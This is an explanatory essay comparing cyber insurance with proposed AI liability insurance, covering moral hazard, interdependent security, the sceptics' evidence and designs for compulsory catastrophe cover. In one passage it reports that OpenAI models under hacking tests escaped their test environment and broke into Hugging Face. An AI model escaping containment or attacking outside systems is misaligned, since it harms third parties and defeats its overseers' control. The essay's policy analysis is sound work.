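# Cyber insurance as a model for AI liability insurance

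## How insurance is meant to make firms safer

Cyber insurance, which has been sold since the late 1990s, pays for losses that follow when computer systems fail or attackers break into them. Since the early 2000s, security economists and governments have hoped that insurers, who would have to pay for breaches, would also push their customers into better security. Some lawyers, economists and insurers now hope that insurance will make artificial intelligence (AI) safer in the same way. They mostly have in mind liability insurance, which covers what the policyholder owes to others it has harmed rather than its own losses. Whether this can work depends first on how an insurer can change a customer's behaviour, a problem that economists had studied on computer networks well before anyone applied it to AI.

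### What a policy does to the incentive to take care

An insurance policy is a contract for a fixed period, usually a year. The customer pays a premium, and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses up to a maximum, called the policy limit. Exclusions name the kinds of loss the policy doesn't cover. *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) distinguishes first-party losses, which the customer suffers itself, from third-party losses, for which others hold it liable. A cyber policy may cover either or both. The premium has to cover the expected loss (the probability of a loss multiplied by its size) plus a margin for administration, capital and profit. Customers accept that margin because they prefer a small certain cost to a large uncertain one.

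Insurance gives a firm less reason to prevent the losses it covers, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a firm faces a 10% chance each year of a $1 million breach, and a security programme costing $50,000 a year would cut the chance to 4%. Without insurance, the programme reduces the firm's expected losses by $60,000 a year, so the firm buys it. If the firm has full cover at a premium that doesn't depend on its security, the programme still costs $50,000 but saves the firm nothing. A firm that looks only at its costs will cancel the programme, raising the insurer's expected payout from $40,000 to $100,000 a year.

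An insurer could try to restore the incentive by matching premiums to expected losses, charging $40,000 to a firm that runs the programme and $100,000 to one that does not. *Cyber Insurance as an Incentive for Internet Security* (Bolot and Lelarge, 2008) showed that even these "fair" premiums can leave the incentive weaker than it was without insurance. An uninsured firm that dislikes uncertainty would pay somewhat more than $60,000 for the programme, because the programme also relieves some of its worry about a ruinous year. An insured firm already has that relief from its policy. To make up for this, the insurer has to add a penalty for careless customers, or a rebate for careful ones, on top of the difference in expected losses.

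*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists pricing as one of several tools. (Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the article.) The simplest is the deductible, the first part of each loss, which the customer pays. In the example above, a $200,000 deductible would restore only $12,000 of the lost $60,000 incentive, and a deductible large enough to restore all of it would leave nothing to insure.

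Premiums that vary with risk do better, provided the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones. They also protect the insurer from a bad mix of customers, since a single price for everyone attracts risky firms and drives safe ones away. But insurers can observe indicators of security more easily than security itself, and the indicators can mislead. Böhme, Laube and Riek mention the American retailer Target, which was certified as meeting the payment card industry's security standard just before attackers breached its systems.

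An insurer can also make cover conditional on particular practices, and refuse to pay a claim if the customer has broken the terms. Insurers check compliance through inspections, either before they sell the policy or while it runs. Inspecting computer systems is expensive because the work is complex and barely standardised, and Böhme and colleagues think the cost may make some kinds of cover uneconomic. The harshest measure is refusing to insure a firm at all. Its effect depends on whether the firm can operate without a policy, which is one reason why proposals for compulsory insurance matter to the argument. Insurers can also pay for research into prevention, spread safer technology among their customers, or lobby governments for stricter rules.

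The security writer Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Insurance and the Computer Industry*, predicted that such tools, especially premiums, would determine which firewalls and operating systems businesses bought. In *The Insurance Takeover*, Schneier (2001) answered the objection that nobody could calculate the premiums by pointing out that insurers already covered satellite launches and a wine critic's palate.

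The claim that insurance reduces harm on balance, even after counting moral hazard, is called regulation by insurance. Trout begins with an ideal case in which an uninsured firm is rational and fully informed, and courts make it pay for all the harm it does. Such a firm already spends on precautions up to the point where another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Insurance cannot improve on that, and moral hazard can make it worse. Insurers can therefore help only if something is already making firms too careless.

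A firm may take too little care because it has few assets. If it has $10 million and might cause $100 million of harm, it can lose only its $10 million and has little reason to guard against the rest. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. An insurer that covers the full $100 million has a reason to care about all of it. But the insured firm may stop worrying even about its own $10 million, and moral hazard generally grows with the policy limit. Trout's other examples of why firms take too little care include overconfident managers, races for market share and the expectation of a government rescue. In each case, theory alone can't settle whether insurance makes firms safer, because that depends on whether the insurer's efforts outweigh the carelessness its cover produces. Trout reports that both sides of the dispute have cases to cite. Insurers have enforced private safety codes, but they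 have also underpriced risk to win customers and encouraged box-checking.

### Who guards the system and who pays when it fails

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that perverse incentives cause at least as much computer insecurity as technical weakness does. He wrote that trouble is likely when the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when it fails.

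Anderson's leading case was fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a court ruled in *Judd v Citibank* that a bank could not defeat a customer's complaint by asserting that its systems were infallible. Federal rules then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. British banks told complaining customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them. In *Liability and Computer Security*, Anderson found that British banks spent more on security, even though American banks carried the losses. British banks bought special hardware to protect customers' PINs, while most American banks used ordinary software. He concluded that British banks used the hardware mainly to show diligence when fighting customers' claims. False claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, although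 British bankers had feared a flood of them under such a rule.

British banks nevertheless suffered more fraud. Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, credits the economist Hal Varian with the explanation that the law shielded British banks from the consequences of fraud, so they grew lazy. Anderson also pointed out, in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, that bank employees could steal from accounts knowing that nobody would believe the victims.

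This evidence is limited because it compares two banking systems that no doubt differed in other ways, and because Anderson did much of the research while advising customers who were suing British banks. If he was right, the case supports placing liability on whoever can best manage the risk. But a liability policy takes part of the loss off that party, which puts it in something like the position of the British banks unless the insurer's tools make up for it. British banks also spent more on security and got less for it, so an insurer that merely counts security products could end up rewarding the wrong spending.

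Liability also does little for buyers who cannot tell good security from bad. Anderson explained this problem using the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might begin by offering the average, $2,000, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price. Only lemons reach the market, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. Software buyers likewise cannot verify a vendor's claims about security, so they will not pay extra for it, and the vendor gains little by providing it. Often the vendor does not know how secure its product is either.

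Certificates are supposed to solve this problem, but vendors usually pay for them and shop around for the most lenient evaluator. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, cite a study by Benjamin Edelman in which about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those certified by one large company. An insurer has more reason to judge accurately, because it loses money when it is wrong.

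*The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore's 2006 review of the field in *Science*, makes a case for insurance as both an incentive for security and a way to measure risk. An underwriter, who decides whether to insure a customer and on what terms, looks at the firm's systems and how it manages them. The resulting premium gives the firm a reason to improve, and the assessment may come with advice on how to do so. Over the years, the insurer also collects data that helps it value risks more accurately, which no single firm has enough breaches of its own to do.

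Yet they found the market "underdeveloped and underused". They attributed this partly to the correlation between computer risks, following work by Rainer Böhme and Gaurav Kataria. A flaw in widely used software can produce claims from many customers at once, which raises premiums and keeps the market small. They doubted that Microsoft could have bought insurance if the law had made software vendors liable for their customers' losses. The other difficulty is that a firm's protection depends on what other firms do.

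### When one firm's security depends on others

Economists call security interdependent when one firm's risk depends partly on other firms' precautions. The attackers who breached Target in 2013 got in through a security hole at one of its suppliers, so Target's own precautions covered only part of its risk. A firm that protects itself also protects its partners, but it receives nothing from them for doing so.

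Bolot and Lelarge added an insurer to Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal's model of this problem. In the model, two connected firms each decide whether to pay for protection. A breach can hit a firm directly or spread from the other firm, and protection stops only direct breaches. Suppose an unprotected firm has a 40% chance of a direct breach, a breach has a 50% chance of spreading, and a breach costs $1 million. A firm's chance of loss is then as follows.

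| | Neighbour protected | Neighbour unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm protected** | 0% | 20% |
| **Firm unprotected** | 40% | 52% |

Buying protection saves a firm $400,000 on average if its neighbour is protected, but only $320,000 if its neighbour is not, because the firm is still exposed to the neighbour's breaches. If protection costs $380,000, each firm will buy it only if the other does, so both may end up protected or neither may. A large network has a tipping point for the same reason. If the number of protected firms is below a certain level, all firms end up without protection, and if it is above that level, they all end up buying it.

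If full insurance is compulsory, the insurer cannot easily base one firm's premium on another firm's conduct, so it charges each firm as though its neighbour had no protection. A firm pays $200,000 with protection and $520,000 without. The $320,000 difference is less than the cost of protection, so neither firm invests, and fair premiums have removed the good outcome that was possible before. But if the insurer takes $40,000 off the premium for a protected firm and adds $40,000 for an unprotected one, the difference grows to $400,000, and each firm invests regardless of what the other does. Bolot and Lelarge concluded from results of this kind that insurance would increase security on the Internet by pushing firms over the threshold. They found that a suitable penalty could also work when insurance was optional.

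The conclusion depends heavily on the penalty. The insurer has to be able to see who is protected and keep charging the surcharge to those who are not. In the example, a rival could offer the careless firm cover for $530,000 and still expect a profit while the neighbour remained unprotected. The gap would fall to $370,000, and the firm would again decline to invest. In an earlier model by Annette Hofmann, which Bolot and Lelarge discuss, investment in security is accordingly higher under a compulsory monopoly than under competing insurers.

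Two years later, Böhme and Schwartz (2010) classified all the market models of cyber insurance they knew of in *Modeling Cyber-Insurance*, and were much less hopeful. They noted that informal arguments favoured insurance as a way to align incentives, while formal results cast doubt on whether a market would be viable at all. *The Economic Case for Cyberinsurance*, for instance, argued informally that insurance would raise investment in security, encourage common standards and increase overall welfare. Bolot and Lelarge do not really contradict this scepticism. They worked out what insurance could achieve if insurers sold it on the right terms, and admitted that their results would not by themselves create a market.

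Later work has not settled whether insurance makes firms safer. In a two-firm example by Böhme, Laube and Riek, each firm does best to spend little on security whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both spent more. There is no tipping point after which firms would keep investing on their own, so the insurer's prices have to keep rewarding investment. Böhme, Laube and Riek think a monopoly insurer could best coordinate firms in this way, but it would also overcharge them. Competing insurers would need to share information faster and in more detail than in any conventional line of insurance, and firms that bought no cover could still benefit from other firms' precautions. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) presents a model in which relying on insurers to guide security may reduce firms' total investment in it.

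The models reach different conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about what insurers can observe, how firms affect one another and who competes with whom. Researchers might have been able to use measurements to choose between some of them, but as late as 2019 Böhme and colleagues could find no empirical estimate of interdependent security in a real network.

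## What cyber insurance did for security, and the sceptics' case

Insurers have sold cyber cover for more than 25 years, long enough to compare its results with the early hopes for it. Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that cyber insurance has helped companies pay for incidents and avoid liability, but has done little to make their systems more secure. They expect the same of AI liability insurance.

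### From breach notices to ransomware

The cyber insurance market grew out of a disclosure law. In 2002 California became the first state to require companies to report breaches of residents' personal information, partly because data about thousands of state employees had been stolen. People who learned of a breach could sue, and legal costs soon became one of the largest expenses for breached companies. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 Ponemon Institute study which found that a breached firm spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detection and forensic work, and $170,000 on notifying people. Insurers began to cover these costs and later added other threats such as ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's data and demand payment.

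In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts to Washington to discuss what was limiting the growth of the cyber insurance market. Officials wanted the market to grow because, like the economists, they hoped insurers would learn from past claims which controls worked and reward customers for adopting them, as they had with sprinklers and smoke detectors in buildings. Insurers could also revise their requirements at each yearly renewal, much faster than a regulator could rewrite its rules.

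In 2019 and 2020, however, insurers received an unexpected wave of ransomware claims, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. The table below shows the effect on insurers based in the United States. Premiums and policy numbers up to 2024 come from the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators. The NAIC's newest premiums and policy numbers, and the loss ratios for 2024 and 2025, come from *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). The loss ratios for 2020 and 2023 are from the rating agency AM Best, as reported in Risk & Insurance's *U.S. Cyber Insurance Market Slows, Adapts in 2023*. Those for the other years are from the broker Aon, as reported in *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022* (Ayers, 2023). Small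 differences between years may therefore reflect different methods.

| Year | Premiums | Policies in force | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.25 billion | 3.3 million | about 45% |
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | 4.0 million | 66.9% |
| 2021 | $4.83 billion | 3.7 million | 67% |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | 3.9 million | 45% |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | 4.4 million | 41.6% |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | 4.4 million | 48.7% |
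| 2025 | $7.46 billion | 5.8 million | 53% |

Between 2020 and 2022, total premiums rose by 164% while the number of policies fell slightly, so the average premium per policy went from about $690 to about $1,860. Multiplying premiums by loss ratios gives claims costs of roughly $1.8 billion in 2020 and $3.3 billion in 2022, though this somewhat overstates the growth because insurers count part of each premium as earned in the following year. Although claims cost more in total, insurers brought the loss ratio back to its old level by charging more, which they could do quickly because most policies last only a year.

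The loss ratio is rising again while prices fall. By early 2026, American cyber insurers had cut prices for eight quarters in a row, and the number of claims rose by 20% in 2025. Third-party claims, the kind that AI liability insurance would cover, are up by about 30%, according to AM Best figures in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). These claims usually take longer to settle, so the final cost of recent policies is still uncertain.

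### Missing data and adaptive attackers

Schwarcz and Wolff trace insurers' surprise at ransomware to a shortage of information. American law required companies to disclose breaches of personal data, but mostly did not require them to disclose ransomware, espionage or attacks that knocked their systems offline. Most victims kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Insurers eventually built up records of their own claims, but these soon became outdated. Attackers, unlike fires, adapt to new defences, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's.

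Trout, by contrast, attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic, when companies moved their staff to remote work before they had secured it and attackers exploited the public's anxiety. Insurers, like nearly everyone else, had failed to foresee the effects of a pandemic, but he thinks they otherwise priced cyber risk well in aggregate. He points out that their loss ratio was only 32.4% in 2017, the year of the very destructive NotPetya attack.

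The timing only partly supports Trout. Aon's figures, in *US Cyber Insurers' Performance Improved in 2022 Amid Favorable Trends*, show that claims on stand-alone cyber policies became much more frequent in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic. Frequency fell in 2020, but the average claim grew by 66% that year and another 25% in 2021. The pandemic may explain much of that growth, but an insurer relying on past claims would not have predicted it, and sceptics fear the same problem with AI.

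In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers could model some AI risks, such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and fairly frequent. They are much less hopeful about modelling the harm from AI agents that transfer money incorrectly or chatbots that fail to alert anyone about a suicidal user. If an attacker uses AI to write malware, the victim and its insurer may never find out that AI was involved.

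Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that every new risk starts without loss data, and that AI systems are at least cheap to test. An insurer can hire people to attack a system and look for failures (red-teaming), which nobody could do to a live nuclear power plant. He also expects fewer of AI's failures to come from adversaries who change tactics. This seems right, but red-teaming can only show how a system might fail, not how often customers will run into that failure, and a new version may fail differently. Schwarcz and Wolff likewise accept that accidents could in principle be easier to predict than attacks, but think AI is changing too fast for this to help much outside narrow, established uses.

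### Questionnaires and crude premiums

An insurer can reward good security only if it can recognise it. Cyber insurers have mostly relied on long questionnaires about whether a company encrypts its data, installs software updates promptly or uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). A company can truthfully answer yes and still be exposed, for example because it encrypted its data badly or left a few old accounts without the second check. Technical inspections would reveal more, but brokers and customers resist them, and an insurer that insists may lose business to one that does not. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, and companies learn that better security won't make their insurance cheaper.

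Trout answers that insurers have started to overcome this problem. They now scan customers' systems for weaknesses throughout the year, and work with large cloud providers that can already see much of what insurers need to know. A scan can catch an unpatched server that a questionnaire would miss. But Trout gives no figure for how many customers insurers monitor, and an external scan may not find a forgotten account on an internal system. Insurers also have to use these better measurements to set prices or conditions before customers have a reason to improve.

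In his other reply, Trout accepts that premiums will often be crude. An insurer that charges by size and sector still charges more as a company does more business. Economists distinguish how much of a risky activity someone does from how carefully they do it. A driver, for example, can drive fewer miles or drive each mile more carefully. Trout argues that crude premiums can restrain the amount of activity even when they don't make companies more careful. He thinks this would be valuable in AI, where competition probably leads companies to deploy products too quickly and too widely.

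How much restraint this provides depends on the size of the premium. Suppose a company with sales of $50 million pays $50,000 for cyber cover. If its premium rises in proportion to sales, it pays only a tenth of a cent more for each extra dollar of sales, which will hardly stop it from expanding. Premiums for catastrophic AI risks might be large enough to restrain a developer, but a premium based on revenue would rise by the same amount whether the extra sales came from the developer's safest product or its most dangerous one.

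### Discounts and requirements

Insurers might have little to offer companies for good security, even if they could measure it perfectly. Woods and Moore (2020), in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, examined how insurers' assessments, requirements and services affect their customers' security. They concluded that insurance was a weak form of governance and that discounts gave companies only a marginal incentive to invest in security. Schneier, who in 2001 had expected premiums to determine which firewalls businesses bought, recommended the paper on his blog, Schneier on Security.

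A company that pays $50,000 a year for cyber cover would save $5,000 a year from a 10% discount. If it bought a $100,000 control to get that discount, it would need 20 years to recover the cost from the discount alone. Even a year of free insurance would cover only half the cost. Many companies pay far less for insurance. The NAIC's figures imply an average of about $2,500 in 2024 for a primary cyber policy (one that covers only cyber risk and pays first), so a 10% discount would be worth $250.

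A small discount for a security control may be fair. If the control prevents only $5,000 of insured losses a year, a discount of $5,000 a year is fair. But the insurer has no reason to reward any protection the control also gives to firms it does not insure.

Requirements can be more powerful than discounts, because a company that does not comply may lose its cover. Woods and Moore found that insurers rarely wrote basic security procedures into their contracts. Trout reports that insurers have since reached a consensus on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of attack. This change is the optimists' best example, and it suggests that the market has improved since 2020.

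It is less clear how much credit insurers deserve for the spread of these controls. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* links the rise of multi-factor authentication to insurers' nervousness about cyber risk in the 2010s. That is hard to reconcile with Woods and Moore's finding that contracts still rarely required basic procedures at the end of that decade. Companies also had their own reasons to adopt multi-factor authentication, since attackers often got in using stolen passwords.

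### Evidence on which controls work

Requiring a control helps only if the control prevents losses, and Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers often lack good evidence about which controls do. Some studies do link what an insurer can observe to later claims. The NAIC describes research by the Marsh McLennan Cyber Risk Intelligence Center and the security company Searchlight Cyber on the dark web, a hidden part of the internet where criminals trade stolen information. The research found that organisations with data or mentions there were more likely to suffer an attack and file a claim.

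A correlation between appearing on the dark web and making claims could help an insurer set prices. It doesn't establish that any particular security control would have prevented the claims, because a company may appear there as a result of an earlier breach, or because it is large and attracts attention. Comparing companies with and without a control has a similar problem, since those that adopt one precaution probably take others too. A better test would use the fact that policies renew on different dates. If an insurer began to require a control in January, researchers could compare customers who renewed that month with similar customers who didn't have to comply until they renewed in the autumn.

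The same caution applies to the little evidence that exists for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of the companies surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those companies had no access controls for their AI systems. The 97% figure is weak grounds for an insurer to require access controls unless it also knows how many of the companies without a breach lacked them.

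Insurers could learn much more from investigating their customers' incidents, but lawyers often obstruct this. For *Lessons Lost*, Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) interviewed 69 experts, collected data on commercial relationships and checked their findings in an online workshop. They found that cyber insurance sends work to a small number of incident response firms, and that the lawyers who direct these firms often slow them down with contractual and communication procedures. The study also found that the lawyers tell investigators not to write down how to fix the weaknesses or produce a formal report, and restrict access to any documents that exist.

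The lawyers are trying to protect the company from lawsuits, in which a frank report could become evidence of negligence. As a result, an insurer may pay for an incident without learning which safeguards the customer had in place. Insurers are otherwise well placed to find out. *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) examined 480 partnerships between 24 insurers and response firms, and found that insurers had considerable control over which firms their customers used.

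Interviews are a good way to discover such practices, but they cannot measure how many breaches better reports would have prevented. Schwarcz and Wolff also co-wrote *Lessons Lost*, so it is not independent support for their case. Still, Trout agrees that the problem exists and hampers learning, and he would address it through disclosure rules and clearer assignment of liability. For AI, the finding means that heavier liability could make it harder to learn from accidents, because the more a developer stands to lose in court, the more reason its insurer has to keep the causes confidential.

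### Profit, pricing and harm

Much of the disagreement comes from treating profitable insurance as effective regulation. Cyber insurance has been profitable. Fitch Ratings' *U.S. Cyber Insurance Maintains Strong Profits; Premium Growth Slows* (2024) put the average loss ratio on stand-alone policies at 48% over nine years, including the bad years of 2020 and 2021. Trout gives 40% to 60% as the usual target. He acknowledges that insurers owe some of this success to exclusions and low limits for catastrophic losses, so the profits do not show that they could have covered the whole risk.

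Profits also do not show that insurers price each customer accurately. An insurer can make money by charging every retailer of a certain size the same premium, even if it overcharges the careful ones and undercharges the careless. Individual insurers' results do not show accurate pricing either. Berkshire Hathaway had a loss ratio of 88% in 2025 and Beazley one of 16%, with a similar gap in 2024. Beazley may be better at choosing customers, or it may sell different kinds of policy. At Starr, another large insurer, the ratio fell from 96% in 2024 to under 4% in 2025, which looks more like luck than suddenly better judgement. To test accuracy properly, researchers would need to compare individual customers' premiums with their later claims.

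It is even harder to establish whether insurance has reduced harm. American cybercrime losses rose to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to FBI figures in Beinsure's *US cybercrime losses reach $21 bn as cyber insurance adoption lags* (2026), but they might have risen even faster without insurance. Hinton cites estimates that insurance pays for about 1% of cyber losses worldwide, and that only 10% to 20% of small and midsize businesses buy it. National totals are therefore very weak evidence of what happened to insured companies.

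Claims data are more direct evidence, but still ambiguous. AM Best attributed part of the fall in loss ratios up to 2023 to better security among policyholders, and Aon's figures show that claims on stand-alone policies became less frequent from 2020 to 2022. However, the decline in claims began before the largest premium increases, and insurers may also have dropped their riskiest customers. Fewer claims also do not always mean smaller losses. The insurer Chubb reported that claims from companies with at least $1 billion in revenue recently fell from about 15 to 10 per 100 policies, while the average claim doubled from $2.2 million to $4.4 million, so the cost per 100 policies would have risen from about $33 million to $44 million.

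The sceptics' claim that the market did not deliver what officials hoped for in 2012 is therefore well supported. Their stronger claim, that insurance did little for security, is plausible, but it rests more on how insurers behave than on any estimate of what would have happened without insurance.

### Reporting, audits and tests

Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to act earlier on AI than they did on cybersecurity, by requiring AI companies to report harms and to audit and test their systems before harm occurs. In 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security roundtable, President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which provides for mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to the government. Schwarcz and Wolff think mandatory reporting could have started two decades earlier if officials had not assumed that insurers would collect the data.

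California has moved partly in this direction. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made some AI companies liable for harm caused by their models. A year later he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use. The act caps financial penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that causes over 50 deaths or losses above $1 billion. Schwarcz and Wolff approve of its emphasis on transparency over liability.

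Schwarcz and Wolff's alternative has some of the problems they find in insurance. A regulator that orders an audit also has to decide what the auditor should look for, and they admit that regulators know little more than insurers about which AI safeguards work. Trout adds that nearly all the relevant expertise is inside the AI companies. Reporting is the least controversial part of the proposal. Trout supports it too, because insurers could use the data to price risks and choose better requirements. A regulator can also demand reports from every company, whereas an insurer that asks too many questions may lose the customer.

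## The case for insuring AI liability

Trout agrees with the sceptics that insurers often fail to make their customers safer. He still thinks insurance could reduce the harm caused by frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because their incentives are already so distorted. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells AI insurance and would probably gain from a mandate, though he did the research before joining.

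### Why developers may take too little care

Developers are racing for a market that may have only a few winners, and start-ups spending investors' money have to show rapid growth. New capabilities bring in customers, whereas rivals can copy much of what a developer learns from safety research. If a research programme cost $30 million and would cut expected damages by $10 million at each of five developers, no developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer covering all five would save $50 million. Trout compares this to fire insurance, where an insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood gains when one fire-resistant house protects the houses around it. The argument is weaker if insurers compete, since a rival that paid nothing for the research could undercut the insurer that funded it. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer for the frontier AI industry.

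Developers also share a reputation. An accident at one company could turn the public against all of them, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power, and each developer would prefer that the others pay to prevent one. Overconfidence adds to the problem, because young companies tend to neglect rare disasters and the developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

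Trout thinks these distortions matter most for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Customers can abandon a faulty product, so its maker already has a reason to fix it, but outsiders can't pressure a developer this way. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that had no contract with OpenAI.

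The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that firms may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. Trout is more cautious about this argument than other proponents. He considers which developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, about the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one firm. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay. On his figures from mid-2025, start-ups such as Mistral, then worth about $6 billion, could not, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed more money from investors. He concludes that the other distortions matter more. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, gives judgment-proofness more weight, because the largest harms could greatly exceed what an AI company's assets would sell for.

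Both may be right, since they concern different disasters. A $20 billion policy would greatly increase what a developer worth $5 billion could pay, but would add little for one that can already pay $200 billion. In either case, most of the damage from a trillion-dollar disaster would remain unpaid.

### Two designs for compulsory insurance

Developers have little reason to buy cover for damages they would otherwise escape through bankruptcy, so proponents want the law to require it. Trout compares two ways to do this. One is a broad, shallow mandate, which would require many developers, and many companies that deploy their models, to buy policies with limits of around $100 million, and would let insurers choose the exclusions. Trout expects insurers to underprice these policies to win customers and data, exclude catastrophes, and wait to see what claims come in. Trout also expects the largest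 developers to use captives instead, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure.

A captive can satisfy an insurance mandate without giving any outsider a stake in the firm's safety, because the captive's losses fall on its parent. Captives often pass part of their risk to reinsurers, so an outsider may still have some money at stake, but the parent can choose how much. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored them, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, funded the report.

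Trout's preferred mandate would apply only to a few frontier developers and only to specified catastrophes, with limits of about $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. They would need a high rating for financial strength, and captive insurers that cover only their parent companies would not qualify. With so much at stake on so few customers, an insurer would have to work out how a disaster might happen and then inspect the developers, rather than wait for claims.

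Trout's main precedent is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. By the 1970s, Trout reports, insurers put the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time had put it at one in 20,000. This is encouraging, but reactors change slowly, so an engineer who learns a design can use that knowledge for decades, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months.

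The insurers Trout spoke to might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million, so he would have developers form a mutual insurer or, failing that, have the government force insurers into a pool.

American lawmakers have mostly chosen tools other than insurance. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors. According to Weil, Congress would have to amend it to add insurance.

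### How much a mandate would change

An example with invented numbers shows roughly what a $2 billion policy could do. A developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $20 million a year would halve that chance. It would save society an average of $50 million a year, so it is worth taking. But the developer declines it because it can lose only its $10 billion, so the precaution would save it an average of only $5 million a year.

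Now suppose the developer must buy $2 billion of cover at a premium equal to the expected payout. The precaution would cut this premium from $2 million to $1 million. The developer would still lose all its own assets in a disaster, because the harm exceeds those assets and the policy combined. Its total saving is therefore $6 million, still far below $20 million.

| Cover | Developer's yearly saving from the precaution |
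|---|---|
| None | $5 million |
| $2 billion | $6 million |
| $20 billion | $15 million |
| $30 billion | $20 million |
| $90 billion | $50 million |

The saving passes the cost only when cover exceeds $30 billion, which is more than Trout thinks the commercial market could supply.

Actual premiums would be much higher than the expected payout, which could strengthen the incentive. At 8% of the limit, $400 million of cover would cost $32 million a year. If the insurer halved the price for a developer that took the precaution, the developer would save $16 million on its premium and $5 million of its own expected losses, just enough to justify the cost. Weil welcomes such surcharges as a tax on opacity, which developers could reduce by making their systems easier to evaluate. But an insurer asks 8% for a 0.1% risk because it doesn't know the odds, and it may be just as unsure whether the precaution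 halves them. Cyber insurers have struggled to price cover for individual firms even with years of claims data.

At the coverage limits insurers might realistically offer, the case for a mandate therefore rests mainly on insurers' ability to monitor developers and set conditions on coverage. An insurer could refuse to renew the policy unless the developer took the precaution, and under a mandate the developer would have to comply. The insurer's incentive is limited too, since the precaution reduces its expected claims by only $1 million a year, although an insurer with modest capital might worry about a $2 billion loss far more than that average suggests. Competition between insurers could also undermine the condition, which is another reason to prefer a single insurer.

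Weil accepts that extreme risks would hardly affect premiums, because a catastrophe could exceed what the insurer can pay. But he argues that the precautions that prevent insurable losses are largely the same ones that prevent catastrophes, including security against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of AI agents. The Hugging Face break-in supports his argument, since weak containment could also contribute to a much worse accident. The argument is weaker for safeguards that mainly prevent catastrophes. Stopping a model from helping someone make a pathogen, for instance, might prevent an enormous loss but almost no ordinary claims.

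### Standards and verifiers

Proponents also want insurers to set safety standards, as they have for other technologies. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894 to assess the dangers of electricity. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars for safety.

AIUC is trying something similar with AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. According to CSIS, AIUC requires certification against the standard for coverage and has third parties evaluate the agents every quarter. Vendors may want the certificate even if no law requires it, because it could reassure customers. Fortune (2025) reported that Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, had seen customers hesitate to adopt its coding assistant because of intellectual property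 risks before he invested in AIUC.

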